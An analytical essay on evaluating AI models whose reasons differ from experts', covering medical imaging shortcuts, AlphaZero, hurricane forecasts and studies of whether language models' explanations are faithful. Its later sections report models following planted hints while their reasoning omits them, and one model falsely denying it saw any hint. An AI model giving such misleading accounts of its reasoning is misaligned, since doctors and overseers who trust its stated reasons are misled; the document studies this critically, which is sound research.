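The first of the argument's three cases is a real study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in which networks detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on markers that label the left or right side of the body, because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The heat maps faithfully highlighted these markers. Testing on new data exposed the shortcut, as the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

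In the second case, the shortcut works in every population that researchers can test. For example, sick patients might always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A model that uses position would then give the same answers as a model that uses signs of disease, no matter how much data of this kind researchers collected. They could tell the models apart with a single sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Because no such patient turns up naturally, they would have to create the case by altering an image, or find a hospital that positions everyone the same way.

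The third case involves no shortcut. Two models give the right answer for every possible input, but only one has an internal structure that matches the real causes. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who trusts such an explanation as an account of the causes would be right with only one of the models, and could not tell which one from the accuracy or faithfulness scores.

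The third case does not prevent us from judging soundness, because both models will keep giving the right answers and are therefore sound. A hospital that only needs correct diagnoses can use either. The case matters to a scientist who wants to learn from the model what causes a disease, but agreement with an expert would not settle the cause, since the expert might have the wrong causal theory.

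The second case is more serious for a hospital. The model that uses position is reliable only while sick and healthy patients lie differently, and a new positioning procedure could suddenly change that. A perfect test record is equally likely with either model, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and the hospital cannot use the record to tell which model it has. The record does rule out the many shortcuts that would have failed the test.

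Here an expert's reasons can add something that ordinary testing cannot. If a faithful explanation shows that the model uses the lung tissue, and a radiologist knows from other research that this tissue changes in pneumonia, agreement favours the model that uses signs of disease. The radiologist's knowledge is the kind of outside premise that Oh and Jin say is necessary, but it helps only if it is based on something other than the same X-rays. A radiologist who learned from those X-rays alone might also associate a patient's position with pneumonia, yet sincerely attribute the diagnosis to the lungs.

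## What it means when a model uses factors experts do not mention

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia accurately, but its heat map is brightest around the patient's collarbones, which no radiologist mentions. An evaluator might reject the model as unsound. In this invented case, though, at least four things could explain the mismatch:

- The model uses a shortcut. Technicians place a small marker near the collarbone to show which side of the body is which, and the hospital that supplied most of the pneumonia cases has its own style of marker.
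- The model uses a real signal that radiologists don't know about. Frail patients have less muscle around the collarbones and get pneumonia more often.
- The model uses a signal that radiologists also use but don't mention. They glance at the collarbones to check whether the patient was facing straight ahead, and read the lungs differently if not.
- The explanation of the model is wrong. The model ignores the collarbones, and the heat map is bright there only because it traces sharp edges.

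An evaluator can tell these apart by altering the area around the collarbones in the X-rays, showing radiologists the altered X-rays without telling them what changed, and following patients at other hospitals.

| Explanation | Model's answers when the factor changes | Factor's link to the disease at new hospitals | Radiologists' diagnoses when the factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Change | Weakens or disappears | Usually stay the same |
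| Real signal unknown to experts | Change | Holds | Stay the same |
| Signal experts use but don't mention | Change | Usually holds | Change |
| Wrong explanation of the model | Stay the same | Tells us nothing about the model | Tell us nothing about the model |

Experts can rely on a poor factor without mentioning it, so a change in the radiologists' diagnoses would not prove that the collarbones predict pneumonia. More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. A model could use both the marker and the patient's frailty, so it would lose only part of its accuracy at a new hospital.

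### A shortcut: COVID-19 models in 2021

In 2020, researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 in chest images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee published an audit of the X-ray models in 2021, and Oh and Jin later used that audit as their example of a shortcut. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team therefore built a representative model and hundreds of variations of it.

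The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, explains that because every positive X-ray came from one dataset and every negative one from another, a network could get every training image right by recognising the dataset. The usual statistical corrections don't help, because they need some positive and negative cases from the same source.

The networks' performance halved at new hospitals, which showed that something was wrong but not what it was. Heat maps highlighted the side markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and found that the networks' performance depended on them. They also used a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The altered images usually fooled the original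 networks, so the networks must have been using at least some of what the generative model had changed.

Networks trained on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region, also did much worse on outside images. The researchers had expected fewer problems with this dataset. Janizek warned that a system like this can seem to behave well to someone who looks at only a few X-rays.

Some shortcuts carry real information. DeGrave gave the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. Sau and Ng (2023), in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, point out that some COVID-19 models used the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which usually means the patient is sicker. Such a factor may predict the outcome in many hospitals and still mislead a doctor. A doctor who already knows the patient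 is old and very ill will count the same facts twice if they treat the model's answer as independent evidence from the lungs.

### A real signal: sex in photographs of the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks learned to predict facts about each patient, including several, such as the patient's sex, that nobody had thought a photograph of the retina could reveal.

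The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). For predicting sex, this is

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{man}}) > f(x_{\text{woman}})\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's score for how likely the person is to be male. It is the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.97 in a test group of 12,026 patients and again in one of 999. The networks could not have picked this up from ophthalmologists' opinions, because the correct answers came from patients' records.

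Both test groups came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so this was not a test at new sites. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later models did somewhat worse. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a 2024 review, describes one by Korot and colleagues with an AUC of 0.93 and one by Munk and colleagues with 0.80. The accuracy of Korot's model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside its original dataset. The lower figure is still far better than guessing, so most of the signal seems to be real, but the model may also have relied on something specific to its own dataset.

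People have since described part of the signal. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities in the photographs and a more oval optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One artery also ran closer to the centre of vision. In young adults, a simple statistical model using such measurements had an AUC of 0.78. The networks with higher scores probably used other information as well, although they were also tested on different patients.

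Heat maps have helped less in finding out what that is. The maps for sex from Poplin and colleagues and from Munk's model mostly highlighted the optic disc, while Korot's highlighted the centre of vision. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the maps for diabetic patients highlighted the centre of vision in women and the disc and outer blood vessels in men. The networks may rely on different features, or some of the maps may be wrong. Poplin and colleagues made their maps with separate, smaller networks, so the maps do not directly show what the more accurate networks used.

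The researchers' interpretation of the heat maps also depended on what they expected to see. They called it encouraging when maps for blood pressure and smoking highlighted blood vessels. When some maps for body mass index highlighted the border of the photograph, they suggested that the signal might be spread throughout the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, however, suspected a shortcut when they saw networks respond to the corners of X-rays. Either interpretation could be right, and a heat map alone is not enough to tell which.

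### A real signal that could do harm: race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that standard neural networks can. The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category, not a biological one. They then tested whether the networks were simply detecting something associated with race.

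| Information available | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a dataset not used in training | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Body mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these alternatives came close to explaining the result. The researchers also couldn't trace the signal to any particular part of the image. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was nearly as informative as the whole. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered out the coarse structure, which left images that the radiologists on the team did not recognise as X-rays.

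The evidence from other studies is more mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that, at new institutions, networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but were much worse at predicting race. Its experiments suggested that the race predictions depended on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

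A network that can predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network trained only to detect disease, kept its internal calculations fixed, and trained a new final step to predict race from them. This new step achieved an AUC of 0.86. The information was available inside the network, but the experiment did not test whether the diagnoses depended on it. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their evidence is indirect. They cite earlier work in which X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men, but this disparity could have other causes.

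If a model does use race, it may pass the usual tests and still do harm. Suppose doctors at many hospitals miss a disease more often in Black patients, and developers use those doctors' diagnoses as the correct answers. Race then helps predict the diagnoses, even if the disease is equally common in every group. A model that uses race will predict diagnoses better at each of these hospitals, including those that supplied no training data, but it will be an unsound predictor of who is ill.

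Comparing the model's reasons with a radiologist's would not reveal this, because radiologists cannot see the factor. Developers also cannot easily remove a factor they cannot isolate. Gichoya and colleagues instead recommend measuring a model's performance separately by race, sex and age. In the example above, the doctors' diagnoses contain the error, so this would work only if the researchers gave everyone a test to confirm who had the disease.

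### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is unusual in that experts can test whether an unfamiliar factor is genuine by trying to learn it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many human chess concepts in its internal calculations. This agreement is more informative than most because the program and human players had no games or textbooks in common.

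Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. When AlphaZero considers a move, it compares possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for a pattern in its internal calculations that was at least as strong throughout the chosen continuation as in the rejected ones. In the simplest case, they solved

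$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the program's internal state after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, $z_t^{-}$ is the corresponding state for a rejected one, and $v$ represents the concept. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, keeps the concept simple.

Most of the resulting patterns were of no use. The researchers kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games accounted for them as well as positions from AlphaZero's games did.

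Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. For each concept, they first tried to find the best move in four positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that used the same concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
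| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster had missed the idea but called it "clever" after seeing it.

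The study is better evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero than that they learned these particular concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but they did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. They also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. They did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions. Schut and colleagues accept that some of the grandmasters' improvement could have come from expecting strange moves.

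The improvement is also less certain than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with 11 more correct answers overall. Those figures imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

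Grandmasters did not always use a concept they had learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study's preprint, reports that in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. If so, an expert's rejection of an unfamiliar factor is weak evidence against that factor, even when the expert understands it.

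### How to sort out a mismatch

The cases above suggest that an evaluator should first remove or alter the unfamiliar factor and run the model again. In the collarbone example, this means erasing the marker in some X-rays and changing the muscle in others. If neither change affects the answers, the heat map was probably wrong, unless the model gets the same information from another part of the image. The evaluator should therefore also try removing several likely sources together. When nobody can isolate the factor, as with race, the evaluator has to compare error rates between groups.

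If the factor affects the answers, the evaluator should test the model at new sites where a suspected shortcut would fail. A hospital that uses the same marker on every X-ray is a much better test than one that marks X-rays the way the original hospital does. Accuracy may also fall because the new patients are harder to diagnose, so a fall alone does not show that the model relied on the shortcut. Altering the marker on X-rays from both hospitals would help to show whether the marker caused the fall.

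The next step is to check the factor against outcomes. For example, researchers could measure the muscle around the collarbones in a large group of patients and record who later has pneumonia confirmed by laboratory tests. They should also check whether it still predicts pneumonia among patients of the same age and general health. If it doesn't, it is an indirect measure of age or general health, which the doctor already knows.

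Asking the experts again is worthwhile only after that, and the order of questions matters. Once someone points out a factor, experts may say that they have always used it. This could be true, since the studies of chick sexers and neonatal nurses show that experts leave a lot out of their explanations. But they may also say it because the factor sounds plausible, which is often how people choose reasons for their judgements. The evaluator should therefore show radiologists the altered X-rays before mentioning the collarbones. If their diagnoses change, they were already using the factor.

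An evaluator can use a false factor to test whether experts' claims are reliable when they say, after learning what the model uses, that they have always used it too. Suppose the evaluator tells 20 radiologists that the model uses the collarbones, and 14 say they have always looked there. The evaluator tells another 20 that the model uses the curve of the lowest rib, which the model ignores and which has no known link to pneumonia. If 13 of them say they have always used it, the first group's claims are almost no evidence that they looked at the collarbones. The evaluator should tell the second group the truth afterwards.

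### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Outcomes can sometimes settle whether a model is good without anyone comparing its reasons with experts' reasons. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail about the area around its core. The AI model uses data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, 100 times coarser than the data traditional models use. Google DeepMind calls the reason for the model's accuracy an open research question.

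An evaluator who compared the model's factors with a meteorologist's might therefore have rejected it. Forecasters instead compared its predictions with what the storms did. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' strength about as well as the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and their paths more accurately, by as much as 30% at five days. The Center's forecasters had been using the model since 2025, so they could already see its predictions when they made the official forecasts.

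In early October, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and it did (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but this result fits the model's record over two seasons.

Comparisons with outcomes also exposed a weakness in an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The model predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its predictions of their strength were worse than using historical averages, according to Lowry. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third when applied to the 2025 storms.

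This works because forecasters publish their predictions in advance, learn within days where the storm went, and can repeat the comparison for many storms. Each season also brings new storms that the model could not have trained on. Hospitals that screen for cancer rarely get such quick and complete feedback. Even for hurricanes, a model that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate for rare kinds of storm.

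Forecasters also want predictions to be steady, not just accurate. The National Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials have to plan evacuations around its forecasts, whereas models can change their predictions sharply every few hours. In September, the AI model's predicted path for Hurricane Lowell shifted repeatedly at first, although its average error was lower than any competitor's.

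### The cost of each mistake

An evaluator can reject a better model because its factors are unfamiliar, or mistake a shortcut for superhuman insight. The first mistake could lead doctors to miss diagnoses. Sau and Ng describe neural networks that use electrocardiograms (heart tracings) to detect weak pumping of the heart in people without symptoms, and say that such networks use some features that nobody had previously described. In a randomised trial with 22,641 patients, doctors who had one of these networks diagnosed weak pumping in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors who did not. The evidence did not yet show that this improved patients' health.

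Some people argue that demanding explanations would limit AI to the kinds of reasoning humans can do. Sau and Ng think some explanation is necessary but that requiring complete understanding is unrealistic. They note that doctors use many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But doctors accept those treatments because clinical trials supported them, so the comparison supports testing unfamiliar models thoroughly. It does not justify relying on a model that has only done well on its developers' own data.

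How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on the stakes. If $p$ is the probability that the unfamiliar factor is genuine, $B$ is the benefit of using the model if it is, and $H$ is the harm if it is a shortcut, then using the model is better on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose a model would find five more cancers per 1,000 patients than doctors do now if the factor it uses is a genuine sign of cancer, but would miss 20 more if the factor is a shortcut. The evaluator should then be more than 80% sure that the factor is genuine before using the model. If doctors continued to check every patient and used the model only to flag extra cases, a shortcut would mostly cause unnecessary tests, which are less harmful than missed cancers, so the evaluator would not need to be as sure.

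The hospital can also run the model for a while without showing its answers to doctors. This delays any benefit, but it protects patients if the model relies on a shortcut, and the hospital can collect outcomes in the meantime. Cases where the model and the doctors disagree are the most useful. If the model has a real signal that doctors lack, it should be right in many of these cases, including at new hospitals. A model that is right in 70 of 100 disagreements at the hospital where it was trained, but only 40 of 100 elsewhere, has probably learned something specific to the first hospital.

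## Language models trained on experts' written explanations

Much of the text that language models learn from consists of experts explaining their judgements, in textbooks, case notes, guidelines and commentary on difficult cases. An evaluator needs a heat map or an altered image to find out which factors an image classifier used, but can ask a language model directly, and the reply will usually read like an expert's. But because explanations of pneumonia diagnoses usually mention a white patch, a model that has learned from thousands of them can write that a patch led to its diagnosis even if it used the referral note or something else instead.

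A model can also learn the mistakes experts make about themselves. Harries's family doctors, for example, usually said that a family history of heart disease affected their prescribing, although it rarely did. A model trained on both their decisions and their explanations would learn to prescribe mainly on cholesterol level, but to cite family history as well. Its decisions and explanations would both match the doctors', so its explanations would be inaccurate in the same way. This is an argument from how such models learn, not an experimental result.

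Models learn sound reasons from experts' written explanations, and may learn to use those reasons in their own judgements. A model trained on textbooks that link diabetes to heart disease may well give diabetes more weight when it estimates a patient's risk. But its explanation would probably mention diabetes whether or not it gave diabetes more weight.

### Predicting a decision, giving reasons for it and explaining it

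*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often treat as one when they use language models to account for people's decisions.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision prediction: the model captures what people choose | Accurate predictions of new choices | Why people made those choices |
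| Rationale generation: the model writes coherent, plausible reasons | Readers' or experts' judgements of the text | Whether those reasons produced the decision |
| Decision explanation: the model's account identifies what produced the decision | Tests that link the account to a particular cause and rule out a merely plausible story | Whether the account holds for other tasks and people |

A developer could satisfy the first two by combining a program that predicts choices with one that writes a convincing story about each prediction. Wang argues that to justify the third, researchers have to state what the account is supposed to be right about, such as which information a person used. They then need evidence beyond what such a story-writing program would produce.

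The same distinctions apply when a model explains its own answers, but the explanation is then about the model's decision. Wang points out that reasoning can be faithful to a model's own calculations and still be wrong about why a person made the same choice. If a model trained on doctors' notes cites family history as a reason for its answer, family history could have influenced the doctors, the model, both or neither.

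### Physicians' grades for an AI diagnostician

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CaBot, a system built to imitate the experts who discuss difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal has published these case conferences since 1923. For each new case, CaBot finds two similar ones among more than 6,000 and uses the experts' discussions of those cases as examples. It then searches about 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers and writes a discussion of the possible diagnoses, with citations.

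Five physicians read discussions of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original expert for each case, without being told which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so they probably noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One physician thought CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and the expert's had "AI speech patterns". In 44 of the trials, the physicians also rated the overall quality, the justification for each possible diagnosis, the citations and how engaging the text was for learners. CaBot scored higher than the experts on all four.

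These ratings are good evidence of how well CaBot generates rationales. A separate test measured its accuracy on letters that referred patients with rare diseases to a research network. CaBot's list included the specific disease or gene for 13 of the 26 patients whom the network eventually diagnosed. However, some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 letters that did not, CaBot's list included it for eight.

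Neither test shows whether CaBot's diagnoses depended on the reasons it gave. Buckley and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed normal findings that physicians had specifically looked for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Several models' accuracy fell by only about 2% to 3%, but the researchers did not check whether the models' explanations had cited those findings.

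CaBot's examples also come from conferences that Buckley and colleagues describe as teaching exercises, which show an idealised process of reasoning, not how doctors diagnose patients in practice. A perfect imitation would therefore reproduce how experts present their reasoning to colleagues. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an October review of scoring schemes for such systems, calls faithfulness "the clearest gap".

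### Planted hints

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to give the model a cue that favours a particular answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023. The cues they added to questions, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention the cues.

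In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. All of them write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were text, and the sixth put that answer first in the list. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

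The text hints produced 10,276 such switches, in about a third of the runs that used them. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and the number of parameters a model used did not predict it well. A second method, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods' results differed even more for particular hints.

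| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
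| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. The word search counted any reference to what the professor believed, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning relied on that belief. A model can mention the professor in its reasoning and then present its answer as the result of an independent argument, so an acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to calculate it.

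Reviewers who see only a model's final answer may miss acknowledgements it made in its reasoning. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress this information. A simpler possible explanation is that the final answers were short, since the prompt asked the models only to select an option.

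#### The same test on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the prompt ended with a statement that a particular wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed subtler references to the hint.

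In the same study, five physicians rated the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. ChatGPT scored highest for accuracy and completeness, even though its explanations in the hint test had almost never mentioned the hint. But the physicians did not rate those explanations, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed anything wrong.

#### What a missing hint means

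Following a hint can be reasonable. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, and a model might treat a statement in the prompt as an instruction. But a reader who doesn't know that the hint influenced the answer will misjudge how much new evidence the answer provides. If a referral note says "probably pneumonia" and a language model repeats the diagnosis but cites only the X-ray findings, a doctor may count the referring colleague's guess twice.

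*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account can leave out one influence and still be right about the others, as experts' accounts often are. This defence is less convincing when the reasoning contains a false statement about the influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model's output stated "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had affected the answer.

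### Removing the evidence a model cites

Planted hints test whether an explanation leaves out reasons. To test whether the reasons it does give mattered, researchers can remove the evidence it cites and ask the question again. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every step of its reasoning with a quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

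In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions in a similar way. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was about 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

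There are two simpler explanations. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model, like a good doctor, could use all of them and still give the same answer without any one. Models also change their answers for no apparent reason. The least consistent model, OpenBioLLM, gave a different answer from its usual one in 27% of repeated runs on an unaltered question, and removing a cited concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If both tests used the same settings, removing the concept may have had no effect. Models probably answer easy questions more consistently and more accurately, which could explain why correct answers changed less often.

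Bolla and colleagues also report that two of the models, MiniMax and MedGemma, agreed on 94% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. However, each model's own lists overlapped by only 6% or 7% when it was given the same question repeatedly. The measure may therefore have picked up differences in wording or in which concepts a model happened to list. An evaluator who compared such a list with an expert's would have the same problem.

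### Using explanations to predict new answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. An explanation that describes how the model decides should do so. For example, if a model predicts heart disease and cites the patient's age, a reader should think the model more likely to change its answer for a much younger patient.

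The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about matters such as disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the data, the two questions described real cases that differed in no more than two features. Five other language models, the predictors, saw the first question, the tested model's answer to it and the second question. They predicted the second answer once with the tested model's explanation and once without it. The score was

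$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged across models, explanations helped most with questions about diabetes (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%). In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

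Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations contain anything that other models' explanations lack by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. This is similar to the observer comparison for people.

| Models tested | Score with the model's own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
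| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than other models' explanations in every family. But the other models' explanations still reached 88% to 95% of that score, so most of the benefit came from content that another model could also have written.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The advantage could also arise if a model used the same general beliefs about heart disease to answer the question and to write the explanation. Its explanation would then suit it better than an outsider's would, even if it had no access to how it reached that particular answer. Using the same general beliefs for both tasks also seems to be why Beauvois and Cambon's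 students reported their influences accurately.

#### Explaining unusual behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They had an AI investigator search models' responses for unexpected behaviour, suggest a cause and test it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The code returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma did so in only one of 30.

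The researchers used such experiments to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A separate AI system read the original exchange and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than without them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

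Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved, including on planted hints, which their training had not included. But when the researchers trained two small models on data about themselves and each other, each could predict the other's behaviour as well as that model could itself. The researchers therefore found no evidence of privileged access. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, since the models, training and task were different.

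Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations of unfamiliar cases helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Models with known weights

In all these studies, researchers had to infer what influenced the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead chose the influences themselves. Their co-author Adam Morris also led the study of people choosing homes and films.

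The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each choosing a different kind of thing. "Macbeth", for example, was buying a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers calculated which of two options each shopper would prefer and trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per shopper. The training data did not include the weights.

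The models learned the preferences well. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated at .84 and .87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights fitted to the models' choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, before any training on the choices | .10 | −.01 |
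| Reports after training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on examples of accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The original models served as observers with the same general knowledge but no experience of the choices. Because the weights were random, they could not use common sense to infer whether Macbeth preferred high or low ceilings. The trained models could not have inferred their weights by rereading their choices, because each report came from a new conversation. For the final row, the researchers tested the models only on shoppers whose weights had not appeared in the examples of accurate reports.

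This extra training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not set, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. These results are harder to interpret because general beliefs about what people like could have guided both the choices and the reports.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose high ceilings might also have made it more likely to report that high ceilings matter, without the report depending on how the model chooses.

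### Whether a report and a choice share a mechanism

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested this possibility in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* by examining the calculations behind both tasks. They repeated the shopper experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public, and trained a small set of additional weights on the choices.

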